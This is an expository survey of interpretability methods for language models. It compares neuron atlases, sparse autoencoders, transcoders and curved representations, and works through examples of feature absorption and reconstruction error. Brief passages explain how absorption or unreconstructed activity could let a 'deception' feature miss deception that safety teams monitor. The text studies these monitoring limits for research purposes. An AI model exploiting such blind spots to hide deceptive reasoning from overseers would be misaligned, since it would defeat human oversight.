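Before either Goodfire publication, Arora and colleagues compared neurons with dictionary features on the practical task of finding the smallest set of units that accounts for a behaviour. They tested subject–verb agreement in the Llama 3.1 8B base model. After "The parents", for instance, the model should score "are" higher than "is". The measure, m, is the difference between the two verbs' scores.

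To evaluate a circuit C, they kept its units as they were and set all other units of the same kind to their average activation over the dataset. They then calculated how much of the model's preference survived:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the preference of the complete model and m(∅) is what remains when every unit is at its average. If the complete model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 3.6, faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse and ablated only the circuit, to check that the remaining units could not do the job without it. Across four types of sentence, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both measures, out of roughly 459,000 in the model. Circuits of dictionary features were no smaller.

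Earlier comparisons had favoured dictionaries, and Arora and colleagues give two reasons. First, researchers had treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons, but each coordinate is a weighted sum of thousands of neurons' activations. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the remaining gap came from the method for estimating how much each unit matters. The usual method, integrated gradients, changes the activation in small steps and adds up the estimated effects, which is slow and noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations for the text in question and needs only one backward pass. They ran the final evaluation on the original model, so approximation errors could make them choose the wrong neurons but could not inflate the score.

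Arora and colleagues also applied the method to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, using the chat version of the model, and found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These matched the groups that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model with a learned dictionary. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of one neuron, L23/N8079−, made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most cases.

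The agreement with the earlier study is good evidence that neurons can show the steps of a computation. It is weaker evidence that neurons show them clearly, since people chose 23 of the 257 neurons because their descriptions made sense. One of the six groups, "state", did not change the model's top answer at any strength the researchers tried. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them.

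Shone and Dunlap interpreted each neuron by the words its output vector makes the model more likely to say. They tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. The first of their two posts of November 2026 answers three common objections: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread across many neurons.

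On the first objection, they found that neurons rarely write two unrelated concepts at once, as in the "John" example. On the second, they found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This matters for an atlas because a vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream in layer 10 may still be there for layer 25 to read. Because the layers approximately share a code, the neuron's entry will usually need only one label instead of a different one for every later layer, and readers can compare the output vectors of neurons in different layers.

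On the third objection, Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are distributed. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. A model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France might, for example, draw on neurons for France, for capitals and for European cities. No neuron would have the label "Paris is the capital of France", but a reader could still follow how the model arrives at the answer. Reusing neurons across facts would also explain how a model can know more facts than it has neurons. There are over 8 trillion ways to choose five neurons from 1,000.

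Researchers at Anthropic have also defended a less favourable view of neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call the neuron basis polysemantic because each neuron's activation contributes to several features of the computation, depending on the context. This is compatible with Shone and Dunlap's result, because later neurons may respond differently to the same output vector depending on what else is in the stream. An entry that recorded only the output vector would miss this, which is a good reason for an atlas to include circuits such as those Tigges and colleagues traced.

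### How many neurons one token takes

The 92.2% result came from one model and only part of its MLPs. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all of their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The test allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within that limit.

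As models grow, they keep a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it has to keep still rose about twentyfold. The same happened, less steeply, in the other dense families:

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
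|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from setting the limit at 2.9% of a model's loss, which is stricter for larger models because their loss is lower. If a small model has a loss of 3 and a large one a loss of 2, the limit allows the small model's loss to rise by 0.087 and the large one's by only 0.058. This seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

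These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed, because the two tests differed. Their circuit only had to account for the choice between a singular and a plural verb, and the other neurons kept their average activations, which preserved whatever the sentences had in common. inneratom-ai set the other neurons to zero and required the model to predict every token almost as well as before. Explaining why a model chose "are" may therefore take a few hundred entries of a neuron atlas, while accounting for everything the largest Gemma 3 model does on one token would take 286,000, even if each had a perfect label.

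The test by Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the model's active neurons, but that figure excludes the shared expert, which the test left untouched. Including the shared expert's neurons raises the share to about 18%, according to inneratom-ai, which reduced it to 12% for the same loss by ranking all the neurons together. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the original figure suggests.

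Mixtures of experts raise another difficulty, because the router sorts tokens before they reach any expert neuron. If a router sends mostly chemistry to one expert, all the neurons in that expert will seem to respond selectively to chemistry. To test how much sorting alone could explain, inneratom-ai took two mixture-of-experts models and grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those two models came from how the tokens were sorted. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the objection may not apply there. It would not affect Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, which is a dense model.

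### Whether neurons are special

Selectivity tests don't show whether neurons are better units than other directions. If neurons are arbitrary units, randomly rotating the coordinates should give equally good ones. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran this test on 12 language models, but they rotated the coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. This is a harder test of the view that individual axes matter, because the architecture doesn't give the residual stream a privileged basis.

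De Varda and colleagues matched each coordinate in one model to the coordinate in another model whose activity was most similar over a set of sentences, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They then rotated one model's coordinates at random and repeated the matching. Rotation preserves all distances between activations, so any drop must come from losing the original axes. The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 comparisons. The original axes also matched linguistic properties better than random ones did, including grammatical correctness and how pleasant people find a word. When the researchers instead searched for the best possible rotation, the resulting axes did much better than the original ones. They call the original axes "partially canonical".

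Training produces most of this effect. In small Pythia models, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew to about 0.014. De Varda and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a coordinate of the residual stream may get most of its input from a few MLP neurons and take on their selectivity. If so, the result would indirectly support cataloguing neurons, but they have not tested this explanation.

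An MLP does have a privileged basis, which makes the case for using the original axes stronger. But de Varda and colleagues point out that a privileged axis doesn't have to represent a single concept. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). The directions are perpendicular, so the concepts don't interfere and there is no superposition, yet both neurons respond to both concepts. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition.

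In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) proposes that a well-trained model close to full capacity uses superposition to compress concepts in the residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. The stream needs compression far more. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 dimensions to carry information to and from 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers. Compressing concepts in the neurons as well would add interference at every step, and Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of such computation, expects the noise to become too great. A network could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but that would probably take more capacity than the compression saved.

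Linsefors also cites a result from a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into separately active pieces. It found fewer live pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons. If MLPs held many more mechanisms than neurons, we would expect more live pieces than neurons. But the method could have missed or merged pieces, which would weaken the argument. The other reasons are about tradeoffs, so they make superposition in neurons unlikely but don't show that it is absent.

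If Linsefors is right, a list of neurons suits the MLPs, but the residual stream needs a different list. Other researchers think neurons are unsuitable even for the MLPs. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes that a basic unit should both explain the model's internal activity accurately and stay clear when the text changes. It finds that neurons and learned features both fall short, and extracts alternative units from Gemma and Llama models. For the image network AlexNet, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, explained the network better than its neurons and were easier to interpret. The language-model result is the more serious challenge to a neuron atlas, because AlexNet is even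 older than InceptionV1 and its neurons may suffer from the architectural problems that Cammarata describes.

### What a neuron atlas leaves out

A neuron atlas has no entries for attention, the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. To answer the question about Dallas, a model has to bring what it worked out at the word "Dallas" to the end of the question, where it writes the answer. The atlas might list the "Texas" neurons and the "say a capital" neurons without describing the attention heads that connect them. Neuron circuits don't completely fill this gap. When Arora and colleagues trace influence through an attention head, they hold fixed how much weight it gives to each position, so the trace shows what the head carried but not why it attended to "Dallas" rather than another word. Neuronpedia's separate pages for attention heads cover part of this, but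 their entries differ in kind from those for neurons.

The atlas also has no entry for anything that exists only in the sum of many neurons. Suppose 200 neurons each add 0.05 along some direction in the residual stream. Together they add 10, which may be enough to change the model's answer, but this effect would not appear in any of the 200 entries. The ablation by Tigges and colleagues is some evidence that such sums matter little, since removing all the weak activations together raised the loss by only 2.9%. But loss is an average over all tokens. If a sum of weak activations mattered on one token in 10,000, and removing it raised the loss there by 5, the average would rise by just 0.0005. For a model with a loss of 2, that is 0.025%, too little to notice within a rise of 2.9%. A rare behaviour, such as a response to one particular kind of dangerous request, could depend on such a sum.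 To list it, an atlas would need an entry for the direction itself.

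## The case for cataloguing learned directions

An atlas can list directions in activation space instead of neurons. This depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store concepts as directions in that space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from 2025.

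### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis combines three claims. One is that a concept has a strength, so that a single number can record how medical a text is. Another is that researchers can read this number by projection: there is a direction d for medicine such that d · h rises as the text becomes more medical. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the hypothesis in this form. The last claim is that an activation is a sum of concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes a hidden state as the sum of one vector for each concept it encodes. If we also give each concept a strength s, the three claims together become

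h = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

where dᵢ is the direction for concept i.

A model could satisfy some of these claims but not others. For example, the effect of "not" depends on the word it modifies, so the activation for "not good" is not the sum of a vector for "not" and a vector for "good". A projection of that activation might still correctly classify the phrase as negative.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. Experiments have found counterexamples to the strong version, such as concepts that models arrange in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can reply that it doesn't cover the concept that failed. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to test one claim at a time, naming the model, the location inside it, the concept and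 the texts. They should also state whether they are claiming decodability or control. An atlas entry could have a field for each of these.

Researchers have found directions for many individual concepts, including the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, however, a linear map can recover a country's capital from the country but not a company's chief executive from the company. The difference seems to depend on how often the pairs occur together in the training data, so an atlas of directions may cover frequently mentioned facts better than rare ones.

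Most experiments find that linear readouts and steering work best in the middle layers, but the mathematical arguments for linearity that Lee and colleagues review apply only to the last layer. The case for an atlas of the middle layers therefore has to rely on experiments.

### Finding a direction from labelled examples

The simplest way to find a direction is to collect texts with and without a concept, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. Researchers call the result a difference-of-means vector.

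Suppose that a residual stream has only two dimensions. Each level of formality adds (1, 1) to the activation, and a medical topic adds (2, 0). Eight texts then have these activations:

| Formality | Non-medical text | Medical text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (4, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (5, 3) |
| Average | (1.5, 1.5) | (3.5, 1.5) |

The difference of means is (2, 0), exactly what a medical topic adds, so it works perfectly for steering. Adding it to (1, 1) gives (3, 1), the activation of an equally formal medical text. But it makes a mediocre detector. Projecting onto (1, 0) gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the non-medical texts and 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the medical ones, so a cut-off at 2.5 misclassifies two of the eight texts, because formality also has a component along (1, 0).

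A linear probe learns its direction from the labels instead. In the usual version, logistic regression, the log-odds that a text is medical are w · h + b, and training adjusts w and b to fit the examples. Here the best w points along (1, −1). The first coordinate minus the second is 0 for every non-medical text and 2 for every medical one, so the probe classifies every text correctly. But steering with this direction can also remove formality. Adding (1, −1) to (1, 1) gives (2, 0), which is medical but no longer formal.

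The best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best one for writing it, so an atlas should record which of the two each entry contains.

Difference-of-means vectors are also sensitive to the choice of texts. If the medical texts were one level more formal on average, the difference would be (3, 1), which mixes medicine with formality. One remedy is to use pairs that differ in a single concept. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the classic example, in which the vector from "women" to "men" is close to the vector from "queen" to "king". Such results don't always generalise. According to Lee and colleagues, one set of word vectors solved 75% of analogies on an early test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

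Both methods also require researchers to guess the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the moves of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Probes for whether a disc belonged to the player to move or the opponent were right 99% of the time, but probes for whether it was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time. Researchers who tested only for color might have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board. An atlas built from human guesses would have missed the concept of whose disc it was until somebody thought of it.

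### Finding directions without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts. It has an encoder, which computes how active each dictionary feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those numbers:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one dictionary direction, and f contains one number for each of them. There are many more directions than the activation has dimensions, but σ sets most of the numbers in f to zero. In Gemma Scope 2, σ is a function called JumpReLU, which leaves a reading unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on those dictionaries, give the basic loss as

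L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each. Other designs penalise the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty) or keep only the k largest (TopK).

As a small example, take a three-dimensional activation for a medical text in French that mentions the law in passing:

| Feature | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
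|---|---|---|
| Medicine | (1, −0.75, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| French | (0, 1.25, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Law | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

With h = (4.4, 3.2, 0.5) and no biases, the encoder reads 2 for medicine, 4 for French and 0.5 for law. If every threshold is 1, law drops to zero and the decoder produces

ĥ = 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.4, 3.2, 0)

The squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. If λ is 0.3, the two active features add a penalty of 0.6, so the total loss is 0.85. Keeping law active would remove the error but raise the penalty, and so the total loss, to 0.9. Leaving out a weak concept therefore gives a lower loss, even when the dictionary has a perfect direction for it.

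The features still need labels, which language models usually write, as they do for neurons. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) mapped 16,384 labelled features from the first Gemma Scope and found that many concerned programming, probably because the training data contained a lot of code. An atlas of this kind thus partly reflects the texts its makers chose.

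### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder instead takes the residual stream just before an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Each of its features has an input direction and an output direction, like a neuron, but far fewer features than neurons are active at once. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another in a later layer is linear, which makes it much easier to trace.

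Part of what an MLP does may be close to a linear map, and a transcoder would waste features on approximating it. A skip transcoder therefore adds a linear term, W_skip h, to its output, so the features describe only what the linear map can't. This improves the reconstruction, but leaves the linear part without entries in the atlas.

Vectors persist in the residual stream, so separate SAEs for each layer list the same vector repeatedly. A crosscoder is instead a single dictionary trained on several layers together, so one feature can have a direction in each layer. McDougall and colleagues let every feature read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones, which prevents a feature from using later information to explain an earlier activation. A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to MLPs, so one feature can contribute to the outputs of several MLPs. On the prompts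 McDougall and colleagues traced, cross-layer transcoders generally accounted for the model's prediction with fewer features than single-layer ones.

### What Gemma Scope 2 offers

Gemma Scope 2 covers the base and chat versions of five Gemma 3 models:

| Dictionary | Where it applies | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer | About 16,000 or 262,000 |
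| Wider SAE | Residual stream at four depths | Up to about 1 million |
| Transcoder, with or without a skip term | Every MLP | About 16,000 or 262,000 |
| Crosscoder | Four layers together | About 65,000 to 1 million |
| Cross-layer transcoder | All MLPs of the two smallest models | About 262,000 or 524,000 |

Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to make the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries. Most of the dictionaries come in several levels of sparsity, so users can describe the same activation with about 10 features or with 100 or more. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the medium-sparsity residual stream dictionaries with 262,000 features for finding features connected to a behaviour. Google made the chat versions by training the base-model dictionaries further on the chat models' replies to real prompts.

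Some training choices affect which concepts can have an entry. McDougall and colleagues used an extra penalty on frequently active features to eliminate every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. This probably improves the labels, since rarer features scored slightly higher when a language model used a feature's label to predict where it would be active. But a concept such as "this text is in English" applies to most tokens, so no single feature in such a dictionary can be active everywhere the concept applies.

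The number of entries also overstates the number of concepts. When McDougall and colleagues pooled features from different layers to start a multi-layer dictionary, they kept selecting features for roughly the same concept, so they had to exclude any that closely matched one they had already chosen.

### Why directions make good entries

A dictionary feature captures what many components together add to the residual stream, so "Golden Gate Bridge" can be one entry even if hundreds of neurons and several attention heads contribute to it. This is a better argument for cataloguing directions than compactness is, since Arora and colleagues found that circuits of dictionary features were no smaller than circuits of neurons.

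Researchers can also find millions of directions without choosing the concepts in advance. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so dictionaries of 262,144 features at each layer contain more than 16 million entries for the residual stream alone. Even if most are near-copies of one another, no team could have written that many probes by hand.

Finally, each entry comes with a vector that researchers can add to the model's activations. In Google DeepMind's demonstration, Gemma normally replied that it had no personal preferences, but with "pirate" features activated it named plundering as its favourite activity. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test in *A is for Absorption*, where only one answer counted as success. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of a word, switched off the feature for the correct letter, and set the feature for another, random letter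 to its usual strength. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, this substantially shifted the model's answers to the new letter, though the edit worked completely on some words and did nothing on others.

An entry should record the limits of steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can drift between layers or languages, and that a concept's strength may level off.

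### How the sparsity penalty splits and absorbs features

SAE training penalizes every active feature, and the concepts in a text often nest, as algebra does within mathematics. Suppose a model adds a vector m for mathematics, and a further vector a for algebra or g for geometry. A dictionary with one feature for each of the three vectors needs two active features for every algebra token. But if the algebra feature pointed along m + a instead, it could reconstruct the same activation alone.

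If 400 of 1,000 mathematical tokens are about algebra, 400 are about geometry and 200 are about other topics, a dictionary with separate features for mathematics, algebra and geometry uses 400 × 2 + 400 × 2 + 200 = 1,800 activations. If the algebra and geometry features each include the mathematics direction m, the mathematics feature has to be active only on the other 200 tokens, and the total falls to 1,000. Both dictionaries give equally good reconstructions, so the one with fewer activations has the lower loss.

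If mathematics had no other topics, the broad mathematics feature would be unnecessary and only the narrow features would remain, which is called feature splitting. In the example, the mathematics feature remains but does not activate on 80% of mathematics. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the narrow features have absorbed part of the broad one. Both splitting and absorption tend to increase with dictionary size. A small dictionary has too few features to represent algebra and geometry separately, and a broad mathematics feature reduces its error on more tokens.

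Other sparsity rules lead to the same result. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, point out that under TopK, using one feature instead of two frees a slot for another concept, which reduces the reconstruction error. An L1 penalty also favours the merged feature. If m and a are perpendicular unit vectors, separate features need activations totalling 2, whereas a single feature along m + a needs only √2, about 1.41.

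Chanin and colleagues show how the encoder creates the gap. Let s be the model's vector for "starts with S" and t its vector for the word "short", again perpendicular and of length 1. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| Feature | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | s − δt | s |
| "short" | t | t + δs |

On any other S-word, the activation is s, and only the first feature is active, at strength 1. On "short", the activation is s + t. The first feature then reads 1 − δ and the second reads 1, so the decoder produces

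(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t

The reconstruction is perfect for any value of δ. Suppose 25% of words start with S, including 5% that are the word "short". The average sum of activations is then 0.20 + 0.05 × (2 − δ), which falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Training therefore pushes δ towards 1, where the "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short".

Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned this pattern. When the same concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. The data was built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis, so absorption can occur even if the hypothesis holds perfectly.

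They then found absorption in the first Gemma Scope. A feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" was active on most such words but not on "short", which activated its own feature instead. The "short" feature's direction overlapped only about a fifth as much with a "starts with S" probe, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating it had a large effect on the model's choice of first letter, but this effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe's direction. They found absorption in all of the several hundred dictionaries they tested, and more of it in the wider and sparser ones.

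Splitting does little harm to an atlas. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l, and a reader can easily look up both. Absorption is worse because the examples in an entry don't reveal it. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a "female name" feature that does not activate on "Lily" because another feature covers that name. Similarly, a "deception" feature might miss any kind of deception that has its own feature, and a safety team monitoring the "deception" feature would not know.

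Atlas makers can reduce the problem by listing, under each broad feature, the narrow features whose directions are similar to its own. They could also project the activation onto the broad feature's decoder direction instead of using its encoder. In the example with "short", that direction is still s, and s · (s + t) = 1, so the projection detects what the encoder misses. In a real model, overlaps with other directions would make the projection noisier.

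Another approach changes how the SAE is trained. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian dolls, contains a series of nested dictionaries. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, each dictionary must reconstruct the activation using only its own features. The smallest has too few features to represent algebra and geometry separately, so it has to keep a single feature for all of mathematics.

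Gemma Scope 2 uses a version of Matryoshka training, but McDougall and colleagues still list its effect on feature splitting as an open question. In tests on Gemma-2-2B, Jin and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least splitting and absorption but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Their own method adds a penalty that is lower when one feature represents a concept throughout a batch of texts than when several similar features do. It reduced splitting and absorption less than Matryoshka training did, but it didn't harm reconstruction. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also suppress distinct concepts with similar directions.

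### What the dictionary fails to rebuild

The atlas has no entries for the difference between an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. Researchers usually report this error as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. This number can make the dictionary look much better than it is.

The cause is that many models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, which help to direct attention and often have little to do with the text. They can make most of the variance lie along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that if this direction holds a share w of the variance and the dictionary rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

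total fraction unexplained ≈ (1 − w) × fraction unexplained elsewhere

Suppose that w is 99% and the dictionary misses half of everything else. It will still appear to explain 99.5% of the variance.

Delisle and Tan trained fairly small SAEs on the middle layers of several models. The one for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the remaining error by about a third in this model but by less than 5% in the others, so most of the error had other causes.

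The distortion is smaller in larger, published dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction is typically about 2.1 times the total unexplained fraction. In the first Gemma Scope, the two are nearly equal.

The same direction can mislead researchers who look for important features by ablating each one and measuring the damage. In an experiment on subject–verb agreement, Delisle and Tan chose five features from the 50 whose ablation did the most damage and tried to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, they never succeeded until they excluded features that partly overlapped with the dominant direction, after which they succeeded in 32% of cases. In Gemma-2-2B, where that direction is less dominant, they succeeded in about 64% of cases either way.

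Some of the missing information consists of concepts that the dictionary is too small to include. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on a single subject area explained about 15–20% more variance than the general SAEs of the first Gemma Scope. Larger dictionaries also help, but perhaps only up to a point. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the error into a part that a linear function of the activation could predict and a part that it could not, and found that the second part stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew. That part may include concepts that are not single directions, which adding more directions would not catalogue properly.

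The fraction of variance a reconstruction explains is also an imperfect guide to how well it preserves the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues found that replacing activations with their reconstructions worsened predictions more in the residual stream than in the MLP or attention outputs, although the fraction of variance unexplained was roughly the same.

The absence of an active "deception" feature is therefore weak evidence that a model is not representing deception. An atlas can show how large the dictionary's reconstruction error is on each token. Researchers investigating a false answer can run the model twice, once with the original activation and once with only the part the dictionary rebuilds. If the second run gives a different answer, the false answer depended on something the atlas does not list.

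## The case for cataloguing subspaces, curves and role bindings

Some of what a dictionary fails to reconstruct may be concepts that are not single directions. The day of the week is the best-studied candidate. Because Monday follows Sunday, the days form a cycle and do not fit along a single direction. If a model gave each day its own perpendicular direction, every pair of days would be equally far apart and the order would be lost. Several models instead place the days around a circle.

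### The circle of weekdays

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day k at the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)):

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, while Monday and Thursday are 1.95 apart. Moving forward one day is always a turn of 51.4 degrees, so three turns from Saturday lead to Tuesday.

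Neither coordinate is much of a concept by itself. The first measures how close a day is to Monday, but has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday. Any other pair of perpendicular axes in the plane would describe the circle equally well, so a natural atlas entry is the whole plane, with each day's position marked on it.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never occur together. An atlas could list latitude and longitude separately if they are independent, but it could not do the same with the weekday coordinates, because if the first is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78.

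To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary features with similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They tested whether models use the circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in it with an average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has a circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

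Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and could not tell whether such features were rare or their method had missed them. Researchers have since reported more. For example, *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes a sphere on which models place the stars and constellations.

Curved concepts, which these papers call manifolds, also affect steering. On the circle above, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the centre and far from the point for any day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along a straight line with steering along a curve fitted through the average activation for each day. Llama 3.1 8B's preferred answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but jumped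 between days that are not neighbours along the straight line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, steering along the curve kept the outputs on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural ones than straight-line steering did.

### What the circle is for

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than turning halfway round a circle of months. When they took the part of the activation that carries the sum in "6 + 8 =" and copied it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying that part from a month question into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114.

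The sum lies on circles for numbers, where each position gives the remainder after division by a number such as 2, 5 or 10. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 17, which is at position 1 on the circle for 2, position 2 on the circle for 5 and position 7 on the circle for 10. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, which work on months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Steering along the number circles required a push ten times the natural size, so the circles may not be the whole mechanism.

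This is compatible with the earlier experiment, because the model can use the month circle to represent which month the question names even if the arithmetic happens elsewhere. An entry should therefore describe the circle as storing the month, without implying that the model calculates by turning it.

It is also unclear whether the points between days on the circle represent times of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" towards Wednesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts but found that clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed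 the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. The activations moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days. Gupta and colleagues also explain that Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth changes because they steered in layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered in layer 2, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and abruptly between days.

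The best entry for the weekdays is therefore a plane with seven marked positions, not a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are themselves discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour or temperature might behave differently.

### Covering a curve with dictionary features

Defenders of learned dictionaries can reply that many directions together approximate a curve. The best evidence for this comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model represents how many characters the current line already contains. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. Replacing the part of an activation that lies in this six-dimensional subspace with the part for another count changes where the model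 breaks the line.

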